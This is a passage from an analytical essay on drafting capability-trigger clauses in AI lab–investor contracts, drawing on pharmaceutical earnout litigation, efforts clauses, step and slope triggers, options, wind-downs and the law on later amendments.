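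The appeal should cover only whether the panel tested the wrong model, ignored the agreed method or had an undisclosed conflict of interest. It should not include a new test, because a model just below the threshold could pass by luck on a second attempt. The six-month limit on notices serves the same purpose. The companies could share the panel's fees in advance and have the loser repay the winner's share, up to a cap a small lab could afford.

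The default needs the most care. If the default is that the trigger has not occurred, the investor in the licence example could reduce the lab's 80 to nothing by preventing the panel from forming, perhaps by objecting to every candidate. If the default is that the trigger has occurred, the lab could gain 80 in the same way. So neither company should be able to bring about the default.

The parties can name three panel members and two substitutes when they sign, confirm them each year, and authorise an arbitration institution to fill any vacancy within 14 days. If the institution doesn't fill it in time, a single arbitrator with a technical adviser should decide whether the trigger has been met. The default then applies only when a properly formed panel can't reach a majority, for instance because one member falls ill and the other two disagree.

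In those rare cases, it is usually sensible to keep the existing terms, because the company asking for a change should have to show that it is due. But if a clause is meant to restrict a dangerous model, wrongly assuming that the model is below the threshold could do far more harm than a few months of unnecessary restrictions, so the parties may prefer to treat the trigger as met until the panel finds otherwise.

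## Governing what the parties do before the trigger

A panel can only test the model the lab has built, and both companies may have spent years influencing what that model can do. A party that loses when the trigger is met has a reason to slow the work, and a party that gains has a reason to rush it or to optimize the model only for the test.

Suppose a drug company has bought a small firm and its one drug. Finishing development will cost 30, the approved drug will earn 70, and the buyer owes the firm's former owners a milestone payment of 50 on approval. Assume that approval is certain if the buyer finishes. Finishing the drug would earn 40 more than it costs, but the buyer would lose 10 after making the milestone payment. So the buyer stops development, and the former owners lose the 50.

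A buyer's promise to keep working changes its choice only if the sellers can enforce it. If they are sure to win damages of 50, the buyer loses 10 by finishing and 50 by stopping, so it finishes. If they have only a one-in-ten chance of proving a breach, stopping costs the buyer an expected 5, so it stops. For the promise to work, the sellers need at least a one-in-five chance, which depends on the evidence they can get.

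Buyers often resist these promises. According to Freshfields, they argue that they already have good reason to work hard, particularly after a large up-front payment. As the example shows, this argument is weak because the up-front money is spent whether the buyer continues or stops, so it gives the buyer no reason to continue.

### Two ways to measure effort

Efforts clauses usually take one of two forms. An inward-facing clause requires the buyer to make the same effort it makes for its own similar products, and an outward-facing clause requires the effort that similar companies would make.

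Sellers can prove a breach of an inward-facing clause largely from the buyer's own files, but the clause gives them little protection if the buyer habitually neglects its products. A buyer can't use those habits as a defence under an outward-facing clause, but a judge then has to decide what a hypothetical company would have done, and each side will bring experts who disagree. Three disputes in Delaware, whose courts hear many of the largest US merger cases, illustrate both kinds of clause.

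### Auris and the robot contest

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health in 2019 for $3.4 billion, plus up to $2.35 billion if its surgical robots met ten milestones. Auris's leaders feared that J&J would favour Verb, a rival robot it was already developing, so they negotiated an inward-facing clause. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026), J&J had to match its usual efforts for "priority medical device products" of similar potential at a similar stage. It could consider ten factors, including expected profit, but it could not act to avoid an earnout or let the cost of one influence a decision.

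Within days of closing, J&J set up a contest between Verb and iPlatform, Auris's main robot. More than 80 Auris staff left their planned work to prepare an early prototype for seven operations much harder than those the first milestone required. iPlatform won, but J&J combined the two robots anyway and moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the project. Within a year, every engineer on iPlatform's original clinical engineering team had left.

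J&J counted the missed milestones as a gain, which the contract forbade. When its chief executive asked why the combined robot was worth less than the two separate ones, the finance chief replied that the figure improved "when you consider what will also happen with the contingent payment". J&J never submitted iPlatform to the FDA and paid none of the $2.35 billion contingent payment.

J&J argued that the ten factors let it weigh profit and competition against the milestones. The judges read the factors as letting J&J choose between reasonable routes to a milestone, but they did not think the factors let it treat iPlatform worse than a priority product. The only priority product was Velys, J&J's orthopaedic robot, which had not been through a contest or merger.

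J&J did better on Monarch, Auris's other robot. One Monarch milestone depended on a J&J catheter, and a patient had died in a study of that catheter. J&J tried to persuade the FDA that it didn't need new trials, failed, and missed the deadline. The trial judge thought these efforts flawed in hindsight but reasonable, because J&J had been trying to reach the milestone. Such a clause allows a party to make mistakes in pursuing a milestone but not to sacrifice it to another business goal.

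The sellers also had a motive to aim at the milestones. One J&J executive complained that the Auris team cared too much about quick clearance and too little about "a great product with commercial viability". Auris wanted to start with simple operations, such as gallbladder removal, and add harder ones later. The trial judge accepted that plan, partly because J&J had used the same approach for Velys. Pursuing the narrowest version of a milestone isn't always gaming, so a drafter who wants to forbid gaming has to define where it begins.

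The outcome of the appeal depended on the first milestone, worth $400 million. It required clearance by the end of 2021 through "510(k)", the FDA's quicker route for devices that resemble one already on sale. Four months after closing, the FDA said robots like iPlatform could no longer use that route for their first clearance. They could use "De Novo" review, for novel devices, which J&J's staff expected to add only about 60 days.

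In 2024 the trial judge ruled that De Novo approval should count under the implied covenant of good faith, which lets Delaware courts fill gaps in a contract. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that part of the ruling because it found no gap to fill. The companies had written 510(k) into every regulatory milestone although De Novo review already existed, and the FDA had warned Auris before signing that 510(k) might not be available. The court noted that the companies could have added "any successor or alternative pathway".

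The ruling on the later iPlatform milestones survived the appeal. Those milestones also required 510(k) clearance, but J&J could have used that route for further operations once iPlatform had De Novo approval for its first. J&J therefore had to seek De Novo approval, even though it would not itself have triggered a payment to the sellers, because it was a step towards the clearances that would.

The trial judge had awarded more than $1 billion, including $300 million for the first milestone. After the appeal, the final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the sellers' law firm. About $61 million of that, before interest, was for fraud. J&J's chief executive had told Auris that one $100 million Monarch milestone was so certain that it was effectively up-front money. Ten days before that conversation, J&J's deal team had been briefed on the patient's death and the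 FDA investigation that followed. Auris did not learn of either until after the deal closed.

### Alexion and the price of a lost chance

Alexion bought Syntimmune in 2018 for $400 million, plus up to $800 million for eight milestones that all depended on one drug. It promised to use commercially reasonable efforts for seven years. The drug supply was contaminated, patients had adverse reactions, and trials halted during the pandemic.

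AstraZeneca bought Alexion in July 2021, after promising its shareholders $500 million in recurring savings. In September new trial data arrived, and a first assessment found the drug's safety profile unchanged. By the next day, people inside Alexion believed development would stop. An outside consultant later found enough evidence to resume the trial, but Alexion ended the programme in December.

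The sellers won in 2024. Fierce Pharma's *AstraZeneca's Alexion loses $130M to Syntimmune shareholders in post-merger payment suit* quotes the judge's conclusion that ending the programme "fell short of the typical efforts" of a hypothetical company, which suggests the clause was outward-facing. The judge also found that AstraZeneca's savings target had influenced the decision. The target was a real business reason, but a typical company developing the drug presumably would not have had one like it.

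In *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (Zurn, 2025), Alexion owed $130 million for the first milestone, which the drug had already met. The other seven milestones were worth $670 million, and nobody could know how many the drug would have reached, so Zurn awarded the sellers the value of their lost chance to earn those payments.

Suppose a drug is in trials for two diseases, with a 40% chance of reaching a late-stage trial for one and an independent 50% chance for the other. The buyer owes 100 if the drug reaches that stage for at least one disease and another 100 if it does so for both. The chance of both is 40% of 50%, or 20%. The chance of at least one is 40% plus 50%, minus the 20% counted twice, or 70%.

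| Payment | Condition | Chance | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | At least one disease reaches a late-stage trial | 70% | 70 |
| 100 | Both do | 20% | 20 |
| 200 | | | 90 |

If both payments would have fallen due in three years, the judge reduces the 90 to its value today. At 4% a year, that is 90 divided by 1.04 three times, so the sellers get about 80 of a possible 200.

The real chances for the two diseases were 43% and 50%, which gave a 71.5% chance of at least one and a 21.5% chance of both, on two payments of $120 million. Zurn did the same for every milestone and reached an expected total of $219.7 million, worth $180.9 million when Alexion ended the programme. The discount rate was 3.58% for most of the milestones but 9% for the sales milestone, because sales rise and fall with the wider market and investors want a higher return for bearing that risk. The trial judge in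 the Auris case had already used probabilities this way, applying an 80% chance to each of five later iPlatform milestones worth $750 million in total. This produced the $600 million in contract damages that survived the appeal.

Alexion argued instead that the sellers had to show that a milestone was more likely than not. The sellers asked for every milestone in full, about $755 million with interest, compared with roughly $220 million under Zurn's method. On the probabilities Zurn accepted, only two milestones had a better than even chance, and paying only those two in full would have come to $270 million before discounting. On the lower estimates Alexion made just before it ended the programme, the same rule would probably have awarded nothing. Weighting each payment by its probability makes the award depend less on which side of 50% an estimate falls.

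The estimates still matter a great deal. Zurn rejected those of Syntimmune's largest shareholder because they dated from 2018, when the drug was aimed at other diseases. An expert's database overstated success because companies under-report failed trials, and the expert also made mathematical errors. Zurn used Alexion's own figures from shortly before the disputed trial data arrived. Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025* advises companies to remember that a court may later read the expected values they record. The advice is sensible, but it gives a buyer a reason to record low estimates, or none.

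The case was still unfinished in August 2026, when Zurn (2026) was settling in a letter ruling how to calculate interest for the final judgment. Alexion will get back about $12 million because Syntimmune broke a promise about how it made the drug.

### Cephalon and the drug that kept failing

The buyer won in the third case. Cephalon bought Ception in 2010 for $250 million and promised up to $400 million more for one antibody, half for approvals in asthma and half for approvals in an inflammatory disease of the oesophagus. The outward-facing clause quoted in *Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc* (Glasscock, 2024) required Cephalon to work as hard as another company of similar means and skill would, given the project's difficulty and expense. The contract otherwise gave Cephalon complete discretion over the business.

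Before the sale, the oesophagus treatment had missed one of its two main goals in a trial of 228 children and adolescents, because patients on the placebo also reported feeling better. After the purchase, Cephalon took two proposals to the FDA in December 2010 and a third the following spring, with help from former Ception staff. The FDA rejected all three. Cephalon then looked for a subgroup of patients who clearly benefited, found none large enough to study, and stopped in November 2011.

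Teva, which had bought Cephalon a month earlier, spent about $1 billion bringing the asthma treatment to market. It paid the sellers the full $200 million for that half of the deal.

The sellers read the clause as requiring Cephalon to continue unless that would be unreasonable, and the buyers said it required only good faith. According to Gibson Dunn (2024), Glasscock asked whether a reasonable company in the same circumstances would have continued, and found no breach.

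Alexion and Cephalon both abandoned a struggling drug under an outward-facing standard, so the type of clause can't explain why only Alexion lost. Cephalon had made repeated attempts and received refusals from a regulator. Alexion had a consultant's report that favoured continuing, and its parent company was looking for savings.

Three cases are too few to show which standard favours buyers, and companies settle many of these disputes privately. Buyers also win for reasons other than the standard. Pierson Ferdinand's *Court Of Chancery Rules Astellas Not Obligated To Pay $115 Million* (2026) reports another buyer victory, in March 2026.

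### What an investor or a lab could do

No drug case settles how a court would treat an AI partnership, but the parties face similar temptations. In the software-engineer clause, the investor's exclusive licence ends when the lab's model passes a test, so the investor has a reason to slow the lab and the lab has a reason to hurry. If the lab would lose money or freedom by reaching the trigger, it would instead have a reason to delay. The table pairs the most likely moves with the evidence that would reveal them.

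| Move | Who is tempted | How it would show | Duty that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying computing power late, or too little | An investor that loses at the trigger | Delivery logs, set against the schedule and against what its own AI teams received | Minimum capacity each quarter, with deadlines extended for any shortfall |
| Withholding consent to a financing or a new supplier | The same investor | Requests left unanswered or refused without reasons | A written answer in 15 days; silence counts as consent |
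| Declaring early | A lab that gains at the trigger | Internal results worse than those in its notice | Access for the panel to all results, including failed runs |
| Training towards the test | The same lab | Scores that fall on fresh tasks | A ban on training on the test tasks or close copies, and records of training data |
| Delaying a release | A lab that loses at the trigger | Staff using a model stronger than any on sale | Reports on every new model, and testing on fixed dates whether or not the lab has released it |

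Computing power is the easiest of these to police, because its use is logged. An inward-facing standard would suit an investor that runs its own AI research, since its internal teams would serve as the comparator, as Velys did for J&J. An outward-facing standard would suit it less well, because only a few cloud companies can supply a leading lab and they keep their contracts private, so a judge would struggle to determine what is typical.

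Both standards are weak when applied to a lab. The lab may have only one leading model in development, with nothing to compare it to, and its usual practice may change several times during the contract. Its competitors' practices are secret.

Consent is harder to police than computing power. Outsiders still can't be sure why Microsoft held back its approval of OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and an investor with a right to refuse can nearly always give an innocent reason. If the contract sets a time limit and requires the investor to give reasons, the lab at least gets a document it can use later, much as the finance chief's reply helped Auris's owners.

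If a lab has trained its model towards the test, the model should do worse on tasks the lab could not have seen. Suppose the model completes 66% of the 200 agreed tasks but only 48% of 200 new ones of the same kind. If the two sets were equally hard, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. But the new tasks may be harder, so a panel should have the same engineers write both sets at once and keep one sealed.

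The contract has to explicitly ban training on the test. Morrison Foerster describes a 2025 case in which a buyer tried to avoid an earnout by claiming that the seller's founder had not run the business as the contract required. The judge refused to read such a duty into the contract. A lab that trained on the test could similarly argue that the contract did not forbid it. The ban should also be narrow, since a coding lab will train on thousands of engineering tasks for good reasons. A ban on training on the test tasks or copies of them, and on buying similar tasks from the people who wrote them, is narrow enough to enforce.

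Delay would be the hardest to detect from outside, because a lab can use a strong model internally for months before selling it. An investor would need regular access to internal results, or an auditor who has it. This can be done, since METR received benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models in 2026. Freshfields notes that buyers in acquisitions try to narrow reporting duties because sellers can use the reports to build a lawsuit. AI partners that compete with each other also have reason not to show their results to a rival. An auditor who reports only whether the lab has kept its promises would partly address both objections.

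The appeal in the Auris case also matters for any trigger that names a test. If the operator withdraws the test, a Delaware court may well refuse to substitute another, because it is well known in the industry that benchmarks become obsolete, and the parties could have provided for it. The party that gains at the trigger should insist that the contract say "or its successor" and name a person to choose the successor if the parties disagree.

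Damages would be harder to calculate than under a drug contract. Suppose an investor supplies too little computing power, and the lab's chance of reaching the trigger during the contract falls from 70% to 40%. If ending the licence is worth 60 to the lab, the lost chance is worth 30% of 60, or 18. A drug contract states what each milestone pays, but here a judge would first have to decide what ending the licence is worth. The probabilities would also be less reliable, since there is no long record of similar projects and the best forecasts would probably be the lab's own.

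*Calculating Earnout Damages* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) advises parties designing an earnout to consider how damages would be calculated. Parties to an AI partnership could avoid most of that calculation by agreeing on a fixed sum for each month that capacity arrives late. Courts generally enforce such sums if they are a reasonable estimate of the loss.

### What efforts clauses cost, and the case for listing duties

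An efforts clause takes away some of a party's control over its own business. A company that owns two competing robots would normally be free to compare them and combine the best parts, but J&J's decision to do so helped cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. The duty also passes to later owners. AstraZeneca and Teva each acquired a company that was already bound, and AstraZeneca's plans for savings conflicted with a promise it had not negotiated. The term in the Alexion contract was seven years, which would be a very long time to owe chips to an AI lab whose methods had fallen behind.

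Neither side can be sure what the clause requires until a judge rules. In the Auris case the parties exchanged more than 1.5 million documents, took 78 days of depositions and called 32 witnesses. The sellers sued in October 2020 and got their final judgment in January 2026, a span in which several generations of AI models could be released.

These costs make a list of specific duties attractive. Freshfields reports that universities often require companies that license their discoveries to reach certain milestones by fixed dates. Morrison Foerster advises buyers and sellers to specify their terms as fully as they can, because courts are reluctant to add any. The contract for Shire's 2012 purchase of FerroKin removed the need to judge anyone's effort by treating a $45 million milestone as met on 31 December 2015, whether or not the late-stage trials had begun. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Spotlight*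 explains that Shire had to pay although it had stopped developing the drug. A fixed date works for a payment, but it would defeat the purpose of a clause that is supposed to depend on what a model can do.

One weakness of a list is that a party can do everything on it and nothing else. An investor could deliver every promised chip and still keep its best engineers away from the lab. A list can also become outdated, since an amount of computing power that looks generous at signing may be trivial three years later. Drafters can reduce the first problem by banning deliberate obstruction, and the second by revising the quantities every year under an agreed formula.

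The wording of that ban makes a large difference. Alexion had promised not to take any action whose *primary purpose* was to avoid a milestone. The sellers failed to prove such an intention behind some of its earlier decisions, and Zurn did not need to decide whether the final one broke the promise. The Auris contract also forbade decisions that took the cost of an earnout into account, so the sellers did not have to show that avoiding payment was J&J's main aim. For the software-engineer clause, the duties might read:

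> The Investor will supply at least the computing capacity in Schedule B each quarter. If it supplies less, every deadline in this clause is extended until it has made up the shortfall. Within 30 days of finishing training a model, the Lab will report the model's score on the practice tasks to the auditor, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Lab will not train any model on the test tasks or on copies of them. Neither party will delay or obstruct the trigger for reasons that include what it would lose if the trigger occurred.

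The practice tasks are separate from the test, so reporting on them reveals nothing about it. The final ban covers only delay and obstruction, because a ban on acting to gain the trigger's benefits would stop the lab from working hard to reach the trigger, which is usually what the investor is paying for. Proving why an investor refused consent or kept its engineers away would still be difficult. But in both cases that sellers won, they proved their claims largely from the other side's internal documents, so the contract should also require both companies to keep their records of capacity, test results and decisions about the trigger until the clause expires.

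## Choosing what changes when the trigger is met

An efforts clause restrains a party that stands to lose a great deal when the trigger is met. Drafters can also reduce that loss, because they choose both the test and its consequence.

### Payments, prices and control

The consequence may be a single payment, such as the sum a licensee owes when a regulator approves a drug. It may be a price change, such as a cut in the share of revenue one company pays the other. Or it may change who controls something or has access to it, as when an exclusive licence ends.

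Changes of control or access give the companies the strongest reason to renegotiate because they can destroy value as well as transfer it. A payment of 50 only moves 50 from one company to the other, so the payer may dispute it, but the two can't both gain by cancelling it. In the bargaining model, ending the licence cost the investor 100 and was worth only 60 to the lab, so the companies had 40 to share if they dropped the term. A price change falls in between, since it mostly moves money but also affects how hard the payer tries to sell.

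In the drug alliances, partners who restated their contracts mostly changed the payments, which seems to point the other way. But BioSci's count covers all the terms in those contracts, and it doesn't show how often partners rewrite a term that takes away a licence when a contested event occurs.

Mistakes about control are also harder to undo than mistakes about money. If a panel wrongly orders a payment, the receiver can return it with interest. If it wrongly cuts an investor off from a lab's models for a year, the investor's customers may have left by the time anyone corrects the error. If a lab is wrongly made to share its research methods, it can't make the other side forget them.

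| Consequence | Example | Loss to the two companies together | If the finding was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | A fixed sum on reaching a level | None, apart from the cost of disputes | Refund with interest |
| Price | A revenue share falls | Usually small | Recalculate past payments |
| Control or access | An exclusive licence ends | Possibly large | Often no full remedy |

### One cliff or five steps

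In an invented example, a lab earns $50 billion a year and pays an investor 20% of it. The payments stop if a panel finds that a model has reached a stated capability level, so that finding moves $10 billion a year from the investor to the lab. If the contract instead sets five levels and the share falls by four percentage points at each one, every finding moves $2 billion a year.

The five steps add up to the same $10 billion, so they would not reduce the amount at stake if the companies disputed all five at once. Usually the companies will dispute only the level the model is close to, because it will be clearly above or below the others.

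Replacing the cliff with steps lowers what either side would spend to influence the panel. If better experts would raise a company's chance of winning by ten percentage points, they are worth up to $1 billion for each year of payments under the cliff and $200 million under a step. Either sum would pay for a lot of experts, so steps alone won't keep companies of this size from fighting. Steps are a stronger deterrent in smaller contracts. In a contract a thousandth of the size, the cliff moves $10 million a year and a step moves $2 million. If a challenge costs $3 million and one year of payments remains, a party would challenge the cliff with any chance of winning above 30% but would never challenge a step.

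A cliff also distorts the timing of sales. A lab that expects the payments to stop next month saves $200 million by holding back a $1 billion order until then. With a step, it saves $40 million.

Steps take more work to run, since five levels need five definitions and up to five findings. They also weaken the clause when the event has really happened. If the parties wanted the investor's claim to end once AI could do most people's work, a first cut from 20% to 16% does little to achieve that. A model could also plausibly pass several levels at once, given how fast scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose in 2026. If one finding can cover all five levels, the companies are again fighting over $10 billion a year. If the contract allows only one step every six months, the share takes two years to reach zero. The lab pays $4 billion in the first half-year, then $3 billion, $2 billion and $1 billion, which is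 $10 billion more than under the cliff.

Drafters could replace the steps with a slope, so that the share falls by, for example, 0.4 percentage points for each point a model gains between 40 and 90 on an agreed test. No single threshold would matter, but each point would be worth $200 million a year, so a two-point measurement error would always cost one side $400 million a year. Under a cliff or steps, the same error costs nothing unless the score is close to a threshold.

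Bank loans offer some evidence that graded terms last. Many loans have a pricing grid, which moves the interest rate up or down as the borrower's credit rating or debt ratio changes. *Contractual Contingencies and Renegotiation* (Ivanov, 2012) found that refinancing for pricing reasons came about a year later for five-year loans with a grid than for similar loans without one. The average five-year loan is renegotiated after roughly two and a half years, so a year is a long delay. But the study compared grids with no grid, not with cliffs, and a grid relies on figures that accountants or rating agencies already produce.

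Access can change in steps too. A licence could lose its exclusivity at one capability level, its coverage of research methods at the next and its coverage of new models at the last. The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI also attached a capability condition to a fairly small right, allowing OpenAI to release open-weight models, which anyone can download, if they met "requisite capability criteria". The companies did not publish the criteria, but a mistake in applying them would have affected one release rather than the whole partnership.

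### Milestones or royalties

A revenue share can discourage a partner from spending to increase sales, because it reduces what the partner keeps from each one. A one-off payment avoids this problem. Crama, De Reyck and Degraeve (2008), in *Milestone Payments or Royalties?*, modelled a small drug developer that licenses a product to a larger company, which then decides how much to spend on marketing it. With a 20% royalty, the licensee keeps $80 of every extra $100 of sales, so it won't spend $90 to win that $100, although the two companies together would gain $10. If it instead owes a lump sum on approval, it keeps the full $100 and spends the $90.

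A lump sum can still do harm before it is due, as with the buyer that stopped developing a drug to avoid a milestone payment. Savva and Scholtes showed in *Opt-Out Options in New Product Co-Development Partnerships* that a promised royalty can also lead the payer to stop development. A milestone can therefore affect whether the payer finishes development but not how hard it sells afterwards, while a royalty affects both.

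Savva and Scholtes also show that a licensor can earn less by asking for a higher royalty. Suppose a licensee must spend 60 to finish a drug that will then earn either 100 or 200 with equal probability, and it learns which before deciding whether to finish. With a 30% royalty, the licensee keeps 70 or 140, so it always finishes, and the licensor receives 45 on average. With a 42% royalty, the licensee would keep only 58 of the 100, so it abandons the drug in that case. The licensor then receives 84 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 42.

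If a clause raises the share of revenue a lab pays its partner when the lab's model reaches a stated level, the lab might keep the model for internal use, or sell a weaker one, to keep the increase from taking effect. A clause that lowers the share avoids this problem but gives the lab a reason to declare too early that the model has reached the level.

The choice also depends on which party is more optimistic about reaching the trigger. Suppose a lab thinks it has a 60% chance of reaching a level and its investor thinks the chance is 30%. By their own estimates, a promise of $100 million on reaching it has an expected value of $60 million to the lab and an expected cost of $30 million to the investor. If the investor is more optimistic, the lab does better to take cash at signing. According to the 2025 reports, OpenAI's executives believed AGI was close and Nadella was doubtful. A payment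 on AGI would therefore have seemed valuable to OpenAI and cheap to Microsoft, whereas under the actual clause Microsoft stood to lose its access.

Crama and colleagues do find royalties useful when a licensor can't tell how much a licensee believes in the product. The licensor can offer a choice between a high royalty and a larger fixed sum with a low royalty. A licensee that expects big sales will prefer the fixed sum, so its choice reveals its estimate of sales. The model assumes that the licensor makes the offer and has one project with a single research phase. The first assumption fits a lab that several investors want to fund better than one that is running out of cash.

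### Paying for the right to leave

Payments and prices that depend on capability still require somebody to determine that the trigger has occurred, while an option, a right that its holder may use or ignore, does not. Lerner and Malmendier studied 580 research agreements that biotechnology firms signed between 1980 and 2001 to learn when the funder had an option to end the project.

They started from the problem that a funder can rarely prove in court how its money was spent. The typical research firm had signed four other research agreements in the previous three years, so it could easily spend one partner's money on another partner's drug or on work that would mainly impress other scientists. If the partners have already chosen a particular compound, the contract can list the experiments. If they haven't, the funder may see that the researchers are working on something else but be unable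 to prove it.

The model's solution is to let the funder end the project for any reason and, if it does, take broad rights to the results, including discoveries outside the original project. In an invented example that follows the model, the funder must pay 20 to leave.

| | Researchers stay focused | Researchers divert effort |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the product to the funder if the project continues | 100 | 30 |
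| Value of the product to the funder if it leaves | 90 | 27 |
| Value of the side discoveries to the research firm | 40 | 90 |
| Value of the side discoveries to the funder | 16 | 36 |
| Funder's gain from continuing | 100 | 30 |
| Funder's gain from leaving, after paying 20 | 86 | 43 |
| What the research firm ends up with | 40 | 20 |

If the researchers stay focused, the funder does better by continuing, and the researchers keep their side discoveries. If they divert their effort, the funder leaves and takes the discoveries, so they get only the 20. They therefore stay focused, whereas without the option they would have diverted their effort and kept 90. The option also needs a price. If leaving were free, the funder would gain 106 by abandoning researchers who had done nothing wrong, against 100 by continuing. At any price between 6 and 33, the funder leaves only if the researchers divert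 their effort.

The contracts fit this account, though not overwhelmingly. In 39% of the agreements the funder could leave unconditionally, and in 11% it also took broad rights when it did. Only 15% of the agreements that named no specific lead product, where the research was hard to specify, had this combination, compared with 9% of the others. The link was clear among research firms with below-median income. It was about half as strong and not statistically significant among the rest, but the difference between the two groups was not significant either. Rights to leave after a named event, such as a bankruptcy, were no more common when the research was hard to specify. Lerner and Malmendier counted the rights but not the price of using them, so the evidence for that part of the model is weaker.

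An AI investor worried that a lab will spend its computing power on other projects could use this contract almost unchanged. Using it to replace a capability trigger takes some adaptation, because in that case the lab is often the one that wants to leave. Suppose the lab can end the exclusive licence at any time by paying the investor 100, which is what the licence is worth to the investor. The lab will pay if ending the licence is worth 120 to the lab, and stay if it is worth 60. The companies would have reached the same outcomes by bargaining, and this contract doesn't require anyone to decide what the model can do.

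But the price has to be about right. If the licence has become worth 140 to the investor since signing, the lab can still pay 100 to gain 120, and the companies together lose 20. One way to update the price is baseball arbitration, in which each side names a figure and the arbitrator must pick one of them. Taneri and Crama, in *Turning the Tables in R&D Licensing Contracts*, list it among the ways one partner can take a project in-house. The companies would then argue about value instead of capability, which is a more familiar kind of dispute but not always an easier one. In 2025, Goldman Sachs valued OpenAI at two to three times Morgan Stanley's figure.

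Options seem to suit uncertain technology. *Real Options in Technology Licensing* found that companies were more likely to buy options on university inventions when the technology was more uncertain. Crama, De Reyck and Taneri (2017), in *Licensing Contracts*, concluded that an innovator may sometimes do better by giving its partner a buyout option, even though this restricts the innovator's later choices.

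An option can replace a capability trigger when the clause is about money and the party that wants to leave can afford the exercise price. It is a poor replacement when the clause is meant to prevent an investor from getting a powerful system, however much the investor would pay, because the holder will exercise the option when it is profitable, which may be long before or long after the model becomes dangerous.

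### Opting out at a fixed stage

Savva and Scholtes recommend a related right for partners who share costs, which is to leave a project on licence terms agreed in advance. In 2004 the British biotechnology company Cambridge Antibody Technology and AstraZeneca agreed to split the costs and revenues of new drugs equally, and gave each other this right at specified stages. Savva and Scholtes advised Cambridge Antibody Technology, so they are not neutral about the design, but their model explains why it may work.

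Suppose a small firm and its partner split everything equally, and either can opt out in return for a 20% royalty. If a drug will cost another 60 and earn 70, each gains 5 by continuing together. If the small firm opted out, its partner would keep 56, less than the 60 it would have to spend, and would drop the drug. So the small firm stays in. If a drug will cost 400 and earn 1,000, the small firm's half of the cost is 200, which it may not have. If it doesn't, it can opt out and receive 200 in royalties, and its partner still makes 400. Renegotiation might reach the same result, but it takes time and could delay the drug.

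An AI lab and its investor could make the same choice before each large training run. If the investor declined to pay its share, it would move to a non-exclusive licence on agreed terms. The companies would not need a panel to tell them that the stakes had grown, because they could see that from the cost of the run. The model assumes that both partners see the same forecasts and don't hide their efforts. Savva and Scholtes defend this assumption for long partnerships with joint teams, but it would be optimistic for companies that also compete.

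### Dates, wind-downs and older models

If the parties keep a capability trigger, they can use dates to limit how much depends on it. For example, the October 2025 terms set dates of 2030 for Microsoft's access to research methods and 2032 for its rights to models.

With an end date, less money depends on the trigger each year. In the $50 billion example, if the revenue share stops after 2030, a finding at the start of 2027 affects $40 billion in payments, and one at the start of 2030 affects $10 billion. A total cap works the same way, except that payments end sooner if the lab grows. Under the $38 billion cap that PitchBook gives for the real arrangement, the invented lab would stop paying after a little under four years. If the end date or the cap is likely to be reached before the trigger is met, the capability test probably won't affect the payments.

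A start date, before which no finding has any effect, protects the investor's spending. In the bargaining model, the investor refused to build data centres because a trigger that was certain to occur would give the lab half of the gain. An investor that knows it will keep its exclusive licence until 2029 has time to earn the money back.

A wind-down delays the effect of the finding, which gives customers time to move and can keep access in place during a dispute. The panel procedure set out earlier takes at most 124 days with an appeal, so if access continues for 180 days after the notice, nobody loses it before the final decision. The investor may use the delay to sign as many customers as it can, but a drafter can prevent this by limiting the wind-down to existing customers at roughly their current volume. The wind-down shouldn't be much longer than 180 days, because labs replace their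 leading models so quickly that a two-year wind-down could cover a model's whole commercial life.

Letting the investor keep the models the lab made before the trigger reduces the value that the finding destroys, but the contract has to say what "before" means. If it means "released before the finding", a lab that expects to win can hold back its newest model until afterwards. The date training ended is harder to manipulate, particularly if the lab must report each new model to an auditor within 30 days. A lab can also make it unclear whether a model is old or new by training a small model on the outputs of a later, stronger one and calling it an update.

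A party can get around such rules more subtly by moving a model from one category to another. The October 2025 terms counted models intended only for internal use as research, which Microsoft would lose its rights to at AGI. Judging from the published summary, OpenAI could have kept its best system from Microsoft after AGI by using it only internally, though the full contract may have prevented this.

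For the software-engineer clause, the consequence might read:

> A finding takes effect on 1 January 2029 or 180 days after the notice, whichever is later. The Investor's licence to new models then becomes non-exclusive. The Investor keeps its existing rights in every model whose main training ended before the notice, including corrected versions. A model trained on the outputs of a later model counts as a later model. All exclusivity ends on 31 December 2032.

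The investor loses exclusivity but keeps access, so customers who built products on its service can stay on it. The lab can't sell its older models elsewhere until 2033, but this shouldn't matter much once buyers prefer the newer ones. The contract needs to define "main training" in a schedule, because a lab that keeps improving one model through reinforcement learning may never clearly finish training it.

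## Limiting later changes to the clause

The lab and the investor could accept every term drafted so far for the software-engineer clause, then agree a year later to delete them all. A sentence forbidding later changes would not stop them. As Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, wrote in *Beatty v Guggenheim Exploration Co* (1919), "Those who make a contract, may unmake it," and "no limitation self-imposed can destroy their power to contract again".

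### Changes on paper and changes by conduct

Large US companies often choose Delaware or New York law for their contracts, and courts in both states still mostly follow Cardozo. The law firm Debevoise (2022) cites a Delaware ruling from the same year, which held that parties can drop a requirement for written changes by oral agreement or by how they behave. Debevoise describes New York law as the same, but a statute has narrowed the rule there. Under *Section 15-301* (2014), as published by the New York State Senate, if a contract bars oral changes, an oral agreement that the parties have not yet acted on cannot change it, but a signed document can. Under *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 5-1103*, on Public.law, the signed change is valid even if one side gives nothing in return.

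Parties can also lose a term by ignoring it. Benesch's *Course of Performance as Contract Amendment or Waiver* (2026) describes a 2025 Delaware case in which a company's members knew that one of them had never made a required payment. The court found that they had waited so long to demand it that they had waived both the breach and the clause meant to prevent accidental waivers. An investor that ignores four years of missing reports on a lab's practice-task scores could lose its rights in the same way.

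Benesch suggests that the contract list specific conduct that does not count as a waiver, such as accepting a late delivery, and that parties object in writing to every breach. New York courts have enforced lists like this. These lists protect a party that has been careless, but they don't stop two parties from removing the clause if both want it gone.

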